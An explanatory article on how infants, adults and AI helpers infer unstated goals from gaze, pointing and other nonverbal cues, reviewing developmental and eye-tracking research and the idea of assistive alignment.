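# Inferring what people want from gaze, pointing and other nonverbal cues

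## Gaze, pointing and unstated goals: the basic ideas

People communicate a good deal without speaking, as when a diner catches a waiter's eye or a child points at a biscuit tin. A nonverbal cue is observable behaviour other than words that carries information about a person's mind, such as gaze, pointing, reaching or facial expression. Psychologists study how infants and adults read these cues. Engineers build robots and AI systems intended to read them too, because a helper that can act on a glance does not have to wait for an instruction.

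A glance can fit several different wishes. For example, a cook with a pot on the stove might look at an empty spice jar. The cook may want to reorder the spice, or may want a substitute or a different recipe because dinner is already half made. The cook may also want nothing and just happen to be looking that way. An onlooker would see the same look in all four cases. An unstated goal is an outcome that a person wants but has not put into words, and goal inference means estimating what someone wants from what they do and the situation they are in.

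The onlooker might be a housemate or a pair of smart glasses recording egocentric video, which is filmed from a camera the acting person wears and shows roughly what that person sees. The glasses could pass the video to a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images, video or sound as well as text. A cook who cannot easily use their hands might instead steer a robot arm with a joystick, while the robot infers the goal and helps them reach it. Roboticists call this division of control shared autonomy.

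### Deliberate signals and incidental cues

Suppose the cook holds up the empty jar and shakes it at the housemate. This is a deliberate signal, a cue that someone produces so that another person will notice and understand it. The glance at the shelf is an incidental cue, behaviour that reveals something about a person who did not mean to communicate it. Robotics researchers make much the same distinction under other names. *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) calls communication explicit when the sender aims to share specific information, and implicit when behaviour conveys information that nobody deliberately communicated. Its examples of implicit communication include gaze direction, which can reveal what someone is attending to.

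The philosopher Paul Grice had drawn a similar distinction half a century earlier in *Meaning* (Grice, 1957). A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, while a deliberate frown, which may look identical, conveys displeasure only if the onlooker takes it as intended to do so. On Grice's account, a person means something by an act when they intend it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with an admirer to drawing him the same scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he came across it by accident, but the drawing would not persuade him if he took it for a doodle.

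Like the photograph, an incidental glance is evidence whether or not anybody offers it as evidence. This appeals to designers of systems that watch in the background, but it also means the glance must be interpreted carefully. Someone who signals on purpose can choose a gesture to suit the audience and repeat it if the audience doesn't understand, whereas the cook who merely glanced at the jar has done nothing to make the glance easy to read.

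Some behaviour falls between the two. *A New Look at Infant Pointing* (Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, 2007) describes a guest who would like more wine but thinks it impolite to ask, so leaves an empty glass where the host will see it. The guest wants the host to notice the glass but not the wish. Grice gives the example of a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is. A cook could similarly leave the empty jar on the counter for someone to notice, and a camera would record the same thing if the cook had forgotten to tidy up.

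### Fixations, joint attention and pointing

When someone looks around a kitchen, their eyes mostly alternate between resting on one place and jumping to another. The rests are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. A fixation typically lasts a few tenths of a second. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* (Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of 200 to 300 milliseconds, taken from the reading literature. *Low-Cost Eye-Tracking Fixation Analysis for Driver Monitoring Systems* gives an average of 200 to 400 milliseconds and a range of 100 to 600 milliseconds.

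An eye tracker records a stream of gaze positions, and software then has to identify the fixations in it. A common method computes the speed of the gaze between one sample and the next and labels everything below a threshold as fixation. There is no agreed threshold (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2025, *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*), and a different choice yields different fixations from the same recording. Researchers also do not fully agree on what a fixation is. If the cook keeps looking at the jar while turning to reach for a spoon, the eyes rotate in their sockets. The fixation is then over if the definition requires the eye to be still in the head, but it continues if the jar only has to stay in the centre of vision. People wearing camera glasses in a kitchen make such movements all the time.

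Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, hold that joint attention requires two people to look at the same object at once and to know together that they are sharing the experience. *Who Leads and Who Follows* (2025) contrasts this definition with a looser one, which only requires looking where someone else is looking. Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, write that after forty years of work there is still surprisingly little agreement on what joint attention is. The stricter sense, in which each person is aware that the other is attending to the same thing, is more useful for thinking about helpers. If the cook and the housemate both look at the jar and notice each other doing so, the cook may only need to add a raised eyebrow. If glasses silently register the same look, the cook can't rely on it to communicate, because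 the cook doesn't know that anything has registered it.

Pointing is the standard example of a deictic gesture, a gesture that picks out something in the surroundings. The thing that a gesture, glance or word picks out is called the referent. A point without context conveys very little. Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski imagine two people walking down a street when one of them stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. The other is baffled, because the pointer might mean the bicycle, its seat, its colour or the metal of its frame. Even if the pointer clearly means the whole bicycle, the reason for pointing at it is still unknown. Perhaps the companion has been looking for one like it to buy, or the bicycle is a sign that an ex-boyfriend is nearby. The three researchers therefore separate the referential intention (attend to that) from the social intention (what the pointer wants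 the other person to know, do or feel).

People interpret a pointing gesture using common ground, the things both people know that they both know. Suppose I point at some keys. If we both know that you have lost your keys, I am helping you find them, but if we both know that I have lost mine, I am asking you to fetch them. *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures* (Liebal, Behne and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a parent who points at a daughter's backpack on the kitchen counter. If the parent has asked her every day for two weeks to move it, she will know at once what the gesture means. Without that history, the gesture could just as easily be about homework.

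### Five questions for a helper

Between the cook's eyes and a useful act of help lie five questions.

1. Where is the eye or finger pointing?
2. Which object does the person mean, or have in mind?
3. What will the person do next?
4. What outcome does the person want?
5. Does the person want help with it?

Ordinary things can cause errors in measuring where a person is looking or pointing. According to Laborde and colleagues, blinks interrupt an eye tracker's signal, head movements add jitter, and reflections on glasses reduce accuracy. Breazeal and colleagues found that their robot could miss a pointing gesture because the person wore long sleeves, stood too far away or pointed too quickly.

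Even a perfect measurement of gaze direction would not show which object the cook has in mind. The cook may be looking through the empty jar at the paprika behind it, or looking at the jar while thinking about the sagging shelf. People also stare at things without thinking much about anything. Hessels and colleagues question how much thought accompanies an infant's look, and the same doubt applies to an adult waiting for onions to cook.

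Knowing which object the cook is considering narrows down the cook's immediate intention, meaning the next action, but doesn't determine it. Even if the cook really is considering the empty jar, they might take it down, open the cupboard where the spare packets are kept, or go back to stirring.

The same action can serve different goals. A cook who takes down a spice jar may want to read the label before reordering, or to sniff the spice and work out what might replace it. The hand moves in the same way for both. A system can therefore be very good at predicting reaches without being able to identify the reasons for them. Describing a machine as reading "intent" is ambiguous, because the word covers both the grasp and the reason for it.

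Even when an observer guesses a person's goal correctly, the person may not want help. The cook may want more of the spice but look forward to buying it at the market on Saturday. Pointing does not remove this doubt. Tomasello and colleagues list informing, requesting and sharing a feeling as basic motives for communicating, so a cook who points at the empty jar may be telling the housemate that the spice has run out, asking for a new jar, or sharing irritation that someone put it back empty. Research on machines often sets aside the question of whether help is wanted. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) include a look at an empty ingredient box in their scripts for volunteers, but they assume that the user starts every interaction and say that a system that also decides when to act would need new data.

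The questions come in this order because each answer leaves the next one open, but a helper need not answer them in that order. When a dentist holds out a hand without indicating an instrument, an assistant who knows the procedure hands over the right one. The assistant already knows the goal and infers the object from it. The cook's helper can do the same if they know enough about the context.

### What assistive alignment means

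Assistive alignment means getting a system to act on what its user wants, including what the user has not said. The phrase is a description, not the name of an established field. The nearest label is probably "accessibility alignment", which *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* (2026) proposes for AI agents in assistive settings. That label also covers matters such as how an agent confirms an action with a user who cannot rely on a screen.

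Alignment has several meanings in AI research. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An AI that is aligned in this sense may still get the operator's wishes wrong, like a housemate who tries to help a cook by ordering more of the spice when the cook wanted a substitute. Assistive alignment, in the sense used here, also involves getting those wishes right. It is narrower than some accounts because it covers only the user's part. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), treat alignment as a relationship between the AI agent, the user, the developer and society at large. On their account, an assistant that correctly inferred a user's wish to poison the soup, and helped, would be badly misaligned even though it did well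 at assistive alignment.

Unstated goals matter because stated ones are rarely complete. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) lists under-specified, ambiguous and incorrect input among the problems of getting a system to understand what its user is after. A cook who says "sort out the spice", for example, has hardly narrowed the options. It can also be unclear which of a person's wants should count. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) notes that what someone wants at a given moment may not be what their longer-term goals require. If a cook who is trying to eat less salt glances at an empty jar of salty seasoning, promptly reordering it helps with that evening's dinner but works against the longer-term goal, and the glance doesn't show which of the two the cook would stand by.

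### Belief, evidence and confident misreading

The five questions usually have no certain answers, so a helper needs a way to get from a cue to a degree of belief. The standard way is Bayes' rule, which formal models of goal inference turn into equations. The helper starts with a prior belief about how likely each possible goal was before the cue appeared. The next step is to consider the weight of the evidence, which depends on how much more often the cue would occur if one goal were the true one than if another were. Combining the two gives the updated belief.

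Some invented numbers show why the prior matters. Suppose the cook stands near the shelf on 100 occasions and wants to reorder the spice on 10 of them. The cook looks at the empty jar on 8 of those 10 occasions, and on 18 of the other 90, for another reason or none. A look is four times as likely when the cook wants a reorder, but only 8 of the 26 looks occur when the cook wants one. A system that ordered the spice after every look would therefore be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

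The strength of the evidence also depends on which goals the helper is comparing. A cook who wants a substitute is about as likely to look at the empty jar as one who wants to reorder. The look should therefore make both goals more probable relative to wanting nothing, but not change their probability relative to each other. To tell the two apart, the helper needs other evidence, such as a pan already on the heat or a half-written shopping list. Veerabadran and colleagues accordingly want a system for smart glasses to use sound, calendar entries, search history and the user's past habits as well as video.

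Degrees of belief are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the guesses it makes with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. Calibration alone is not enough. In the invented kitchen, a system that ignored the cook's eyes and always put the chance of a reorder at 10 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Even a useful, well-calibrated system will be wrong about one time in ten when it acts on guesses it is 90 per cent sure of.

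A confident misreading is a wrong conclusion about what someone wants, held with enough certainty that the system acts without checking. It differs from a wrong guess offered as a question, which the cook can correct with a shake of the head. The *Position* paper recommends that a system respond to uncertainty cautiously, such as by asking for more context, pausing or declining to act. This is sensible advice, but it works only if the system detects its uncertainty. A system that assigned a 95 per cent probability to the cook wanting a reorder would have little reason to ask, and the cook might learn of the mistake only when the parcel arrived.

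## Experiments on how infants read gaze and pointing

Babies react to other people's glances and gestures months before they understand much speech. For about fifty years, developmental psychologists have studied infants to learn how much a cue can convey without words. In most experiments, researchers have an adult give a cue, vary one thing about it, and record where the infant looks or what it picks up. An infant can't explain its choice, so almost every result has at least two possible explanations. The control conditions therefore deserve as much attention as the main result.

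### Following a turn of the head

In *The capacity for joint visual attention in the infant*, Scaife and Bruner (1975) asked whether babies look where an adult has just looked. They called the work preliminary. Deák (2015) reports in *When and Where Do Infants Follow Gaze?* that, among the youngest infants, 30 per cent of those aged two to four months and 38 per cent of those aged five to seven months followed an adult's turn to the left or right. Deák thinks these figures cannot be interpreted, because each infant had only two trials and Scaife and Bruner did not measure how often babies look to one side when no adult has turned.

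Movement is another complication, because young infants tend to look in the direction something has just moved. Deák describes an experiment in which the pupils of a face slid from one side to the centre. Infants then tended to look in the direction the pupils had moved, even though the face was now looking straight at them. Deák argues that this tendency can explain every published report of gaze following before six months.

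Tang, Gonzalez and Deák (2023), in *The slow emergence of gaze- and point-following*, gave infants a harder test. They saw 43 infants from middle-class Californian families every month from age 4 to 12 months. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in a bare room with three screens on each side, and first learned that every screen could play an entertaining video. An experimenter then made eye contact with the infant and looked at one of the screens, pointed at it, or did both. Tang and colleagues counted a success only if the infant's first look away from the experimenter landed on that screen. The video started soon after a success, and infants who missed saw it later anyway, so all of them got the same number of rewards.

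Before about six months the infants almost never succeeded, although they could turn to most of the screens and liked the videos. Their success then rose gradually. In earlier preliminary figures from the same design, Deák reported that infants followed a look on 4 per cent of trials at 4 months, 29 per cent at 9 months and 41 per cent at 12 months. They did better when the experimenter pointed as well as looked. Even at 12 months they rarely found a screen behind them.

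Tang and colleagues also tested a separate group of 23 infants at only 9 and 12 months, to check whether monthly practice had inflated the results. These infants did better than those tested every month. Practice therefore can't explain the improvement with age, though boredom may have held back the infants tested monthly.

A test with one target on each side shows at most that an infant can tell which way an adult is looking. With three screens on each side, the infant has to work out which one the adult is looking at. One-year-olds do this unreliably, even in a bare room with a reward on offer.

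### Closed eyes and eye contact

An infant who turns when an adult turns may be following the head and ignoring the eyes. In *The Importance of Eyes* (2002), Brooks and Meltzoff tested this by having an adult make the same head movement towards one of two toys with her eyes either open or closed. They gave four trials to each of 96 infants aged 12, 14 and 18 months. An infant gained a point for looking first at the toy the adult turned towards and lost one for looking first at the other toy. The average score was 1.75 when the adult's eyes were open and 0.46 when they were closed. When her eyes were open, 28 of 48 infants also pointed at the toy she turned towards at least once, compared with 8 of 48 when her eyes were closed.

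In a second experiment, the adult wore a cloth band either over her eyes or around her forehead. The 14- and 18-month-olds followed her more when her eyes were uncovered, but Brooks and Meltzoff report no such difference for the 12-month-olds. So 12-month-olds may treat closed eyes as unable to see without understanding that a cloth also blocks the view.

In *The development of gaze following and its relation to language*, Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) repeated the closed-eyes test with 96 younger infants. At 10 and 11 months, infants followed open eyes more than closed ones. At nine months they followed both about equally, with 12 of 16 infants looking at the right toy when the adult's eyes were open and 10 of 16 when they were closed. Brooks and Meltzoff conclude that an important change happens in this short period. However, the direct test of whether the effect depended on age fell short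 of statistical significance, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

Six-month-olds almost never followed gaze in the room with six screens, but *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008) found that they did in an easier task. Infants watched a video of a woman with one toy on either side of her and only had to pick the correct side. Senju and Csibra varied what happened just before she turned. Ten infants saw her look up at them and raise her eyebrows, and they followed her gaze, while another ten saw a moving cartoon cover her head for the same two seconds and did not follow her gaze. In a second experiment, a voice said "Hello" while the cartoon played. Infants followed her gaze if the voice used the sing-song tone that adults use with babies, but not if it used a flat one. Senju and Csibra concluded that young infants follow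 a look when something has marked it as a message for them.

In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) suspected a simpler cause. They showed 22 six-month-olds several versions of the video. The infants again followed the woman's gaze after eye contact, but not when she merely looked down before turning. They also followed it when she looked down and shivered, although a shiver is not a greeting. Szufnarowska and colleagues concluded that infants will follow gaze after any human action that grabs their attention, and suggested that the cartoon had drawn attention away from the woman. Their evidence is also thin. They used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. With the more common two-tailed test, the result for eye contact just reaches significance and the result for shivering just misses it. Six-month-olds in a larger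 sample have also followed gaze without any preliminary cue. Csibra and Senju replied to the criticism in *For the record*. The dispute matters for the distinction between deliberate signals and incidental cues, because if a shiver works as well as eye contact, six-month-olds may not be treating the look as a signal.

### Following a look without understanding it

Looking where someone looks is different from understanding that the person is looking at something. To test for this understanding, psychologists often use habituation. They repeat an event until the infant loses interest, then change one part of it and see whether the infant looks longer again. *Social Cognition and Social Responsiveness in 10-month-old Infants* (Brune and Woodward, 2007) describes an experiment in which Woodward repeatedly showed infants a woman turning to look at one of two toys, such as a teddy bear rather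 than a ball. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, so that the woman looked at the ball if she turned to the same side as before and at the bear if she turned to the other side.

Infants of 7, 9 and 12 months all spent more time looking at whichever toy a woman was looking at. Only the 12-month-olds looked longer when she switched to the other toy than when she looked at the same toy on the other side. The younger infants followed her gaze, but this test gave no evidence that they connected her with the toy she was looking at.

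Brune and Woodward then tested whether 52 infants aged about ten months followed looks and points, and whether they understood that these connect a person with the object of her attention. Infants who readily followed looks and points were no more likely than other infants to understand this connection. However, infants who pointed at things themselves were more likely to understand pointing, and those who shared a lot of attention with a parent during play were more likely to understand gaze. These correlations do not show which ability helps the other to develop, but the results suggest that it's unwise to infer understanding from gaze following alone.

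### What a pointing finger is for

Experiments on pointing can also test whether a child understands the reason for the gesture. In *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game* (2005), Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello tested 60 children aged 14, 18 and 24 months. An adult hid a toy in one of two containers, then pointed at the right one or gazed at it meaningfully. Children of all three ages used these cues to find the toy.

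Following a pointing finger only leads the child to a container. To look inside for the toy, the child has to connect the gesture with the search. Tomasello and colleagues describe a control in which the adult held her hand in a pointing shape, aimed at the correct bucket, while absently inspecting her wrist. The 14-month-olds did not find the toy in this control, or when she gazed at the bucket in a distracted way. Her finger and eyes were directed at the same place as before, but she no longer seemed to be showing the child anything.

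Great apes do badly at this game. They follow the point to the bucket but do not go on to find the food. Tomasello and Carpenter describe a variant in which a human first competed with the ape for food, then tried to reach the right bucket through a hole too small for the arm. This time the apes found the food, although an outstretched arm looks much like a point. Tomasello and Carpenter think the apes understood that a rival wanted what was in the bucket, but did not expect a human to help them by telling them where food was. If so, a species can be good at inferring goals from incidental cues but poor at understanding deliberate signals.

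Liebal and colleagues (2009) varied what infants had been doing with an adult before she pointed at a toy. In the version that Tomasello and colleagues describe, some 18-month-olds tidied up with the adult by putting toys in a basket. When she then pointed at another toy, they put it in the basket. Other infants had been stacking rings on a post with her. When she pointed at the same toy in the same way, they brought it over to stack on the post.

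In a control condition, the infant tidied up with one adult as before, and then a second adult who had not helped walked in and pointed at the toy. Infants did not put it away for her, and most often they seemed to think she was inviting them to look at it. When two adults had each played a different game with the infant, 18-month-olds interpreted each adult's gesture according to the game they had shared with her. Fourteen-month-olds could not do this, but Liebal and colleagues found that they succeeded in a simpler version where the adult either had or had not shared the activity.

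The control shows that context includes the infant's history with the person pointing, as well as the surroundings. Only that history differed, while the room, the toy, the gesture and the infant's own recent activity were all the same. The experiment is relevant to how infants infer what outcome the person wants, as well as which object she means.

Infants also use shared experience to identify which object an adult means. In an experiment by Tomasello and Haberl, described by Tomasello and colleagues, 12-month-olds played with two objects together with an adult. The adult then left, and the infants played with a third object with someone else. When the adult came back, she gestured excitedly towards all three and asked for "that". Infants tended to hand her the one she had not played with. Moll and Tomasello then found that 14-month-olds needed to have shared the first two objects with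 the adult, and that watching her inspect them by herself was not enough.

### Reaches, failed attempts and wants

Other experiments test more directly what infants think a person is trying to do. In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Amanda Woodward (1998) habituated infants to a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy. They did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy. Six-month-olds also distinguished a new toy from a new path, and five-month-olds did so more weakly.

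Infants find it easier to notice that a reach has changed than to predict one. Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported in *Infants generate goal-based action predictions* that 11-month-olds looked ahead to the toy a hand had chosen before, even when the toy was in a new place. When several laboratories repeated the experiment, infants instead looked ahead along the hand's old path (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019, *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*). So it's doubtful that 11-month-olds use a person's goal to predict the next action.

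In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Andrew Meltzoff (1995) had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to do something. In one task, the adult pulled at the ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy and his hand slipped off. Although these children had never seen the toy come apart, they pulled it apart about as often as children who had seen him succeed, and far more often than children who had seen no attempt. Children who watched a mechanical device make similar slipping movements rarely pulled the toy apart.

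The toys may have helped, since a visible join suggests that a toy can be pulled apart. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' behavioral reenactment of "failed attempts"*, argued that toddlers can work out the finished act partly from how the objects move and fit together, without thinking about what the adult wanted. Meltzoff's mechanical device is some evidence against this, but a machine is also less interesting to copy than a person.

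In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help an adult in ten situations. In one, the adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reached for it without success. In the control version, he threw the peg down on purpose and did not reach for it. Children helped more often when he had a problem than in the control version in six of the ten situations, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. Most of the help came before he had looked at the child or mentioned the problem, so the children were responding to incidental cues, or at least to behaviour acted out to look incidental. *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age* (2007), by the same researchers, reports that younger infants also fetched objects that were out of reach but did not help with harder problems.

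The thrown peg is a good control for whether the adult has an unmet goal. It does not test whether children can tell if someone with an unmet goal wants help, because in these experiments such an adult always wanted it. A child who would fetch the peg even for someone determined to manage alone would score just as high.

In all these tasks the adult wants something the child can easily imagine wanting. In *Early Reasoning About Desires*, Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997) tested what happens when the adult's tastes differ from the child's. An adult tried crackers and raw broccoli in front of 159 children aged 14 or 18 months, showing delight at one food and disgust at the other. She then held out her hand and asked for some. Nearly all the children preferred crackers. When the adult had shown she liked broccoli, the 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli, while the 14-month-olds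 gave her crackers.

The younger children saw clear evidence of what she liked but gave her what they would have wanted themselves, a mistake any helper could easily make. Researchers disagree about whether 18-month-olds really do better. In *A re-examination of the Broccoli task*, Ruffman, Aitken and colleagues (2018) challenged the claim that children so young understand desires different from their own.

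### Watching hands during play

In most of these experiments an adult gives one clear cue and then waits, but playing with toys at a table with a parent is much busier. In *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* (2013), Chen Yu and Linda Smith tracked the eyes of one-year-olds and their parents during this kind of play. The infants rarely looked at the parent's face. The two still often looked at the same toy at the same moment, because infants watched the parent's hands, and people generally look at what they are handling. In *Who Leads and Who Follows*, a later study of 12- and 18-month-olds, Yu and Smith found that when children followed a parent's attention, they did so by following gaze less than 15 per cent of the time.

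For *Who Leads and Who Follows*, researchers in East London filmed 24 five-month-olds and 24 fifteen-month-olds playing with their mothers and three toys, and coded where each person looked in every frame. The older infants and their mothers looked at the same toy more often and for longer. Infants glanced at their mothers about three times a minute at 5 months and six times a minute at 15 months. These glances seemed to have little effect, since a mother was no more likely to follow her infant's look to a toy if the infant had looked at her first, and the same was true when the mother led. Much of the joint looking happened because mothers followed their infants. The researchers did not code hand movements, so their results fit with hand-following but do not test it.

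In *The temporal dynamics of infants' joint attention*, Boyer, Harding and Bertenthal compared attention to faces and hands. They showed 22 eight-month-olds, 20 twelve-month-olds and 20 adults videos of women who talked to the viewer while doing things like stacking rings. All three groups looked more at the hands and objects than at the face. This is unsurprising for the adults, because the researchers had asked them to watch as if they would have to copy the actions, but the infants had no such instruction. Where the infants looked depended on what the woman was doing, and the 12-month-olds also followed changes in her gaze more consistently than the 8-month-olds.

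These results are compatible with the laboratory work on gaze. An infant who can follow a parent's gaze may have little reason to do so when the parent is holding the toy, because the hand shows more precisely than the eyes which object the parent is dealing with, though not what the parent wants to do with it.

### Rich and lean readings

Psychologists call an explanation of these findings rich if it credits infants with some understanding of other people's minds, and lean if it relies on habits of attention and learned associations. Tomasello and colleagues defend a rich explanation of pointing, in which a 12-month-old who points is trying to influence what the adult attends to, knows or feels. They attribute this to shared intentionality, which Tomasello and Carpenter define as collaborative interaction in which people share psychological states, such as a goal or a focus of attention.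 On this account, an infant who is tidying up with an adult understands the adult's point at a toy because both know they are tidying up together.

Supporters of rich readings disagree about when infants start sharing experiences. Moll, Pueschel and colleagues (2021), in *Sharing Experiences in Infancy*, contrast Tomasello's answer, 9 to 12 months, with the view that babies already share experiences when they smile and coo at a parent at two months. They take a middle position, arguing that these early exchanges are the foundation but that attending together to a third thing is a real change that comes later.

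Chris Moore and colleagues have argued for a lean interpretation, in which infants point to get a pleasant reaction for themselves. They note that infants sometimes point at things the adult is already looking at. Tang and colleagues think ordinary learning can explain why infants follow gaze and pointing, because infants gradually discover that interesting things tend to appear where adults look. They cite simulations in which a simple learning program, given suitably structured experience, learned gaze-following skills in much the same order as infants do.

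Liszkowski and colleagues tested Moore's proposal that infants point only to get a reaction. They varied how an adult responded when a 12-month-old pointed at something interesting, such as a puppet. Tomasello and colleagues report that infants kept pointing when the adult beamed at them and ignored the puppet, and also when she looked at the puppet and ignored them. They were content when she looked back and forth and shared their interest. In another experiment, 12-month-olds watched an adult search for something she had mislaid. They pointed to it more often than to another mislaid object that she did not need, and showed no sign of wanting it themselves.

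A supporter of the lean reading could still say that infants have only learned which reactions usually lead to more fun. Liebal's experiment is open to a similar objection, since an infant might associate one adult with tidying and another with stacking rings. Brooks and Meltzoff concede that no single study of cues is likely to settle the matter. Philosophers and psychologists have, after all, proposed explanations of even adult behaviour that don't mention minds.

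Some evidence could still favour one side. A learned association should need experience with each kind of situation, whereas an infant who understands seeing should respond sensibly to a new obstacle the first time. The blindfold result counts against a full understanding of seeing at 12 months. If one new insight underlies gaze following, pointing and shared attention, these skills should also emerge close together and be correlated across infants. Moll and colleagues cite a longitudinal study by Carpenter and colleagues in which related skills did emerge quickly and were correlated. But Tang and colleagues found that gaze following grew slowly, and Brune and Woodward found no link between following and understanding. Brune and Woodward also warn that it is circular to treat gaze following as proof of understanding and then use that understanding to explain gaze following. Avoiding this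 requires a separate measure of understanding, such as habituation.

At present the lean reading fits gaze following in the first year better. It explains pointing less well from about 14 months, when infants ignore accidental points and interpret the same gesture differently depending on who makes it. To explain those results, it needs a separate learned association for each person and activity.

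The rich reading also predicts that children care about being understood, not only about getting what they want. Shwe and Markman tested this with 30-month-olds, in a study that Tomasello and colleagues describe. The children asked an adult for something, and the adult misunderstood but happened to hand over the right thing. The children still tried to correct the misunderstanding.

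## Eye-tracking experiments on adults' tasks and choices

In these experiments, researchers track eye movements to try to infer what an adult will do next, what task they are working on, or which of two things they prefer. Eye trackers can measure gaze very accurately. One recent laboratory tracker had an average error of about 0.2 degrees, which is roughly two millimetres on a screen 65 centimetres away. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about the person's mind. The evidence is much better for the next action than for the task or the preference.

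### Looking ahead of the hand

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) had three people each make a cup of tea in a university kitchen. A head-mounted camera recorded each person's gaze to within about one degree, and a second camera filmed the person from across the room. The researchers had moved the kettle, the teapot and other items since the volunteers last saw the kitchen, so the volunteers had to search for them. The researchers then noted what the eyes and hands were doing in each of about 36,000 video frames.

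They divided the recordings into 137 actions on objects, such as lifting the kettle or turning on the tap. On average, the eyes reached an object 0.56 seconds before the first sign of a hand movement related to it, and moved to the next object 0.61 seconds before the hands had finished with the current one. When an action required the whole body to move, the trunk began to move about 0.6 seconds before the eyes reached the object. Someone watching a cook's shoulders might therefore get about a second's warning of a reach, though a turning trunk shows only roughly where the cook is heading.

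How far the eyes lead the hands varies with the activity. Land and colleagues cite a lead of less than 0.2 seconds for single acts of pointing and reaching. Land and Hayhoe (2001), in *In what ways do eye movements contribute to everyday activities?*, compared two food preparation tasks and found that the eyes usually reached the next object before any sign of handling it. *Coordinating vision and action in natural behaviour* reports a longer lead for making tea than for making a sandwich, along with more looks at irrelevant objects. Having to walk around the kitchen did not explain the difference. *Gaze-based intention estimation* (Belardinelli, 2023), a review for roboticists, gives the usual lead when people handle objects as half a second to a second.

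In an experiment by Flanagan and Johansson (2003), adults looked at the end point of an action before the hand got there, both when they performed the action and when they watched another person perform it. *Gaze and Motion Information Fusion for Human Intention Inference*, by Ravichandar, Kumar and Dani, cites this experiment and uses gaze to help an algorithm predict where a person is reaching. But in a shared kitchen, a housemate who looks at a cup may be about to pick it up or may be watching the cook do so.

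Gaze also precedes speech. When Griffin and Bock (2000) asked people to describe drawings of simple events, the speakers looked at each thing about nine-tenths of a second before naming it. Coco and Keller report in *Classification of Visual and Linguistic Tasks using Eye-movement Features* that people who describe a scene in similar sentences also look around it in similar ways. In earlier work, they used this similarity to identify, with better than chance accuracy, which sentence a person had spoken.

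Land and colleagues measured these lead times by starting with actions people had performed and finding how long before each one the eyes had arrived. A helper has to predict an action from a look, and the action may never happen. The tea-making study gives some idea of how hard this is. The researchers could identify a specific function for about a third of the fixations on objects. Some of these guided a hand or helped bring two objects together, such as the kettle and its lid. Others located an object for later use or checked something like the water level. A person who has just located the milk may not reach for it for another minute, and a person who checks the water may see that there is nothing to do.

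When volunteers made tea, fewer than 5 per cent of their fixations during the actions fell on something irrelevant to the task. The researchers already knew the task, so this figure doesn't show that a helper could infer it from gaze alone. The figure also excludes pauses between actions, such as when one volunteer looked out of the window while waiting for the tap water to warm up.

Land and colleagues also describe tea-making as a hierarchy, in which putting the kettle on includes filling it, which in turn includes lifting it and removing the lid. The small steps were easy to see in the recordings because the eyes nearly always made a large jump from one object to the next. The researchers found nothing comparable in the eye or hand movements at the start or end of the larger stages, so the recordings showed individual actions much more clearly than the goals behind them.

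Belardinelli explains this limit using the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's three levels of intention. Motor intentions control movements over hundreds of milliseconds, proximal intentions start and guide an action over a few seconds, and distal intentions set goals over minutes or longer. A lead of half a second is useful for predicting a movement or the start of an action. Belardinelli writes that researchers have used gaze to recognise broad activities such as reading and basic actions such as picking something up, but have found more meaningful intentions harder to capture.

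One volunteer was putting the lid on a full kettle when somebody pointed out that he was making tea for only one person. He turned back, looked at the water and began to take the lid off. His body, eyes and hands all changed course within about a tenth of a second of each other. This was a single incident, but it suggests that gaze may give little warning of even the next action when a person suddenly changes their mind.

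### Guessing the task from eye movements

The idea that eye movements reveal a person's task owes much to the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus. In a book published in English in 1967, he showed how one person looked at an Ilya Repin painting of a man returning unexpectedly to his family. The person viewed the painting seven times, for three minutes each time. In one viewing they just looked, and in the others they had to estimate the family's wealth, give the people's ages, remember their clothes or answer another question. The eye paths looked strikingly different across viewings. The conditions were unusual, since the viewer had a device attached to the eye and could barely move their head.

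Yarbus studied how a known task affects eye movements. Inferring the task from the eye movements is called the inverse Yarbus problem. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested it in 2012 with black-and-white photographs from the Time Life archive. Viewers saw each photograph for ten seconds while either memorising it or judging which decade it came from, how wealthy the people were, or how well they knew each other. The researchers summarised each viewing with seven measurements, including the number of fixations, their average length and the share of time spent on faces. They then used a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to predict the task from these measurements.

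The classifier identified the viewer's task 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The eye movements did contain information, because the classifier could identify the photograph and the viewer more often than chance. People who inspected the scan paths could not identify the task either.

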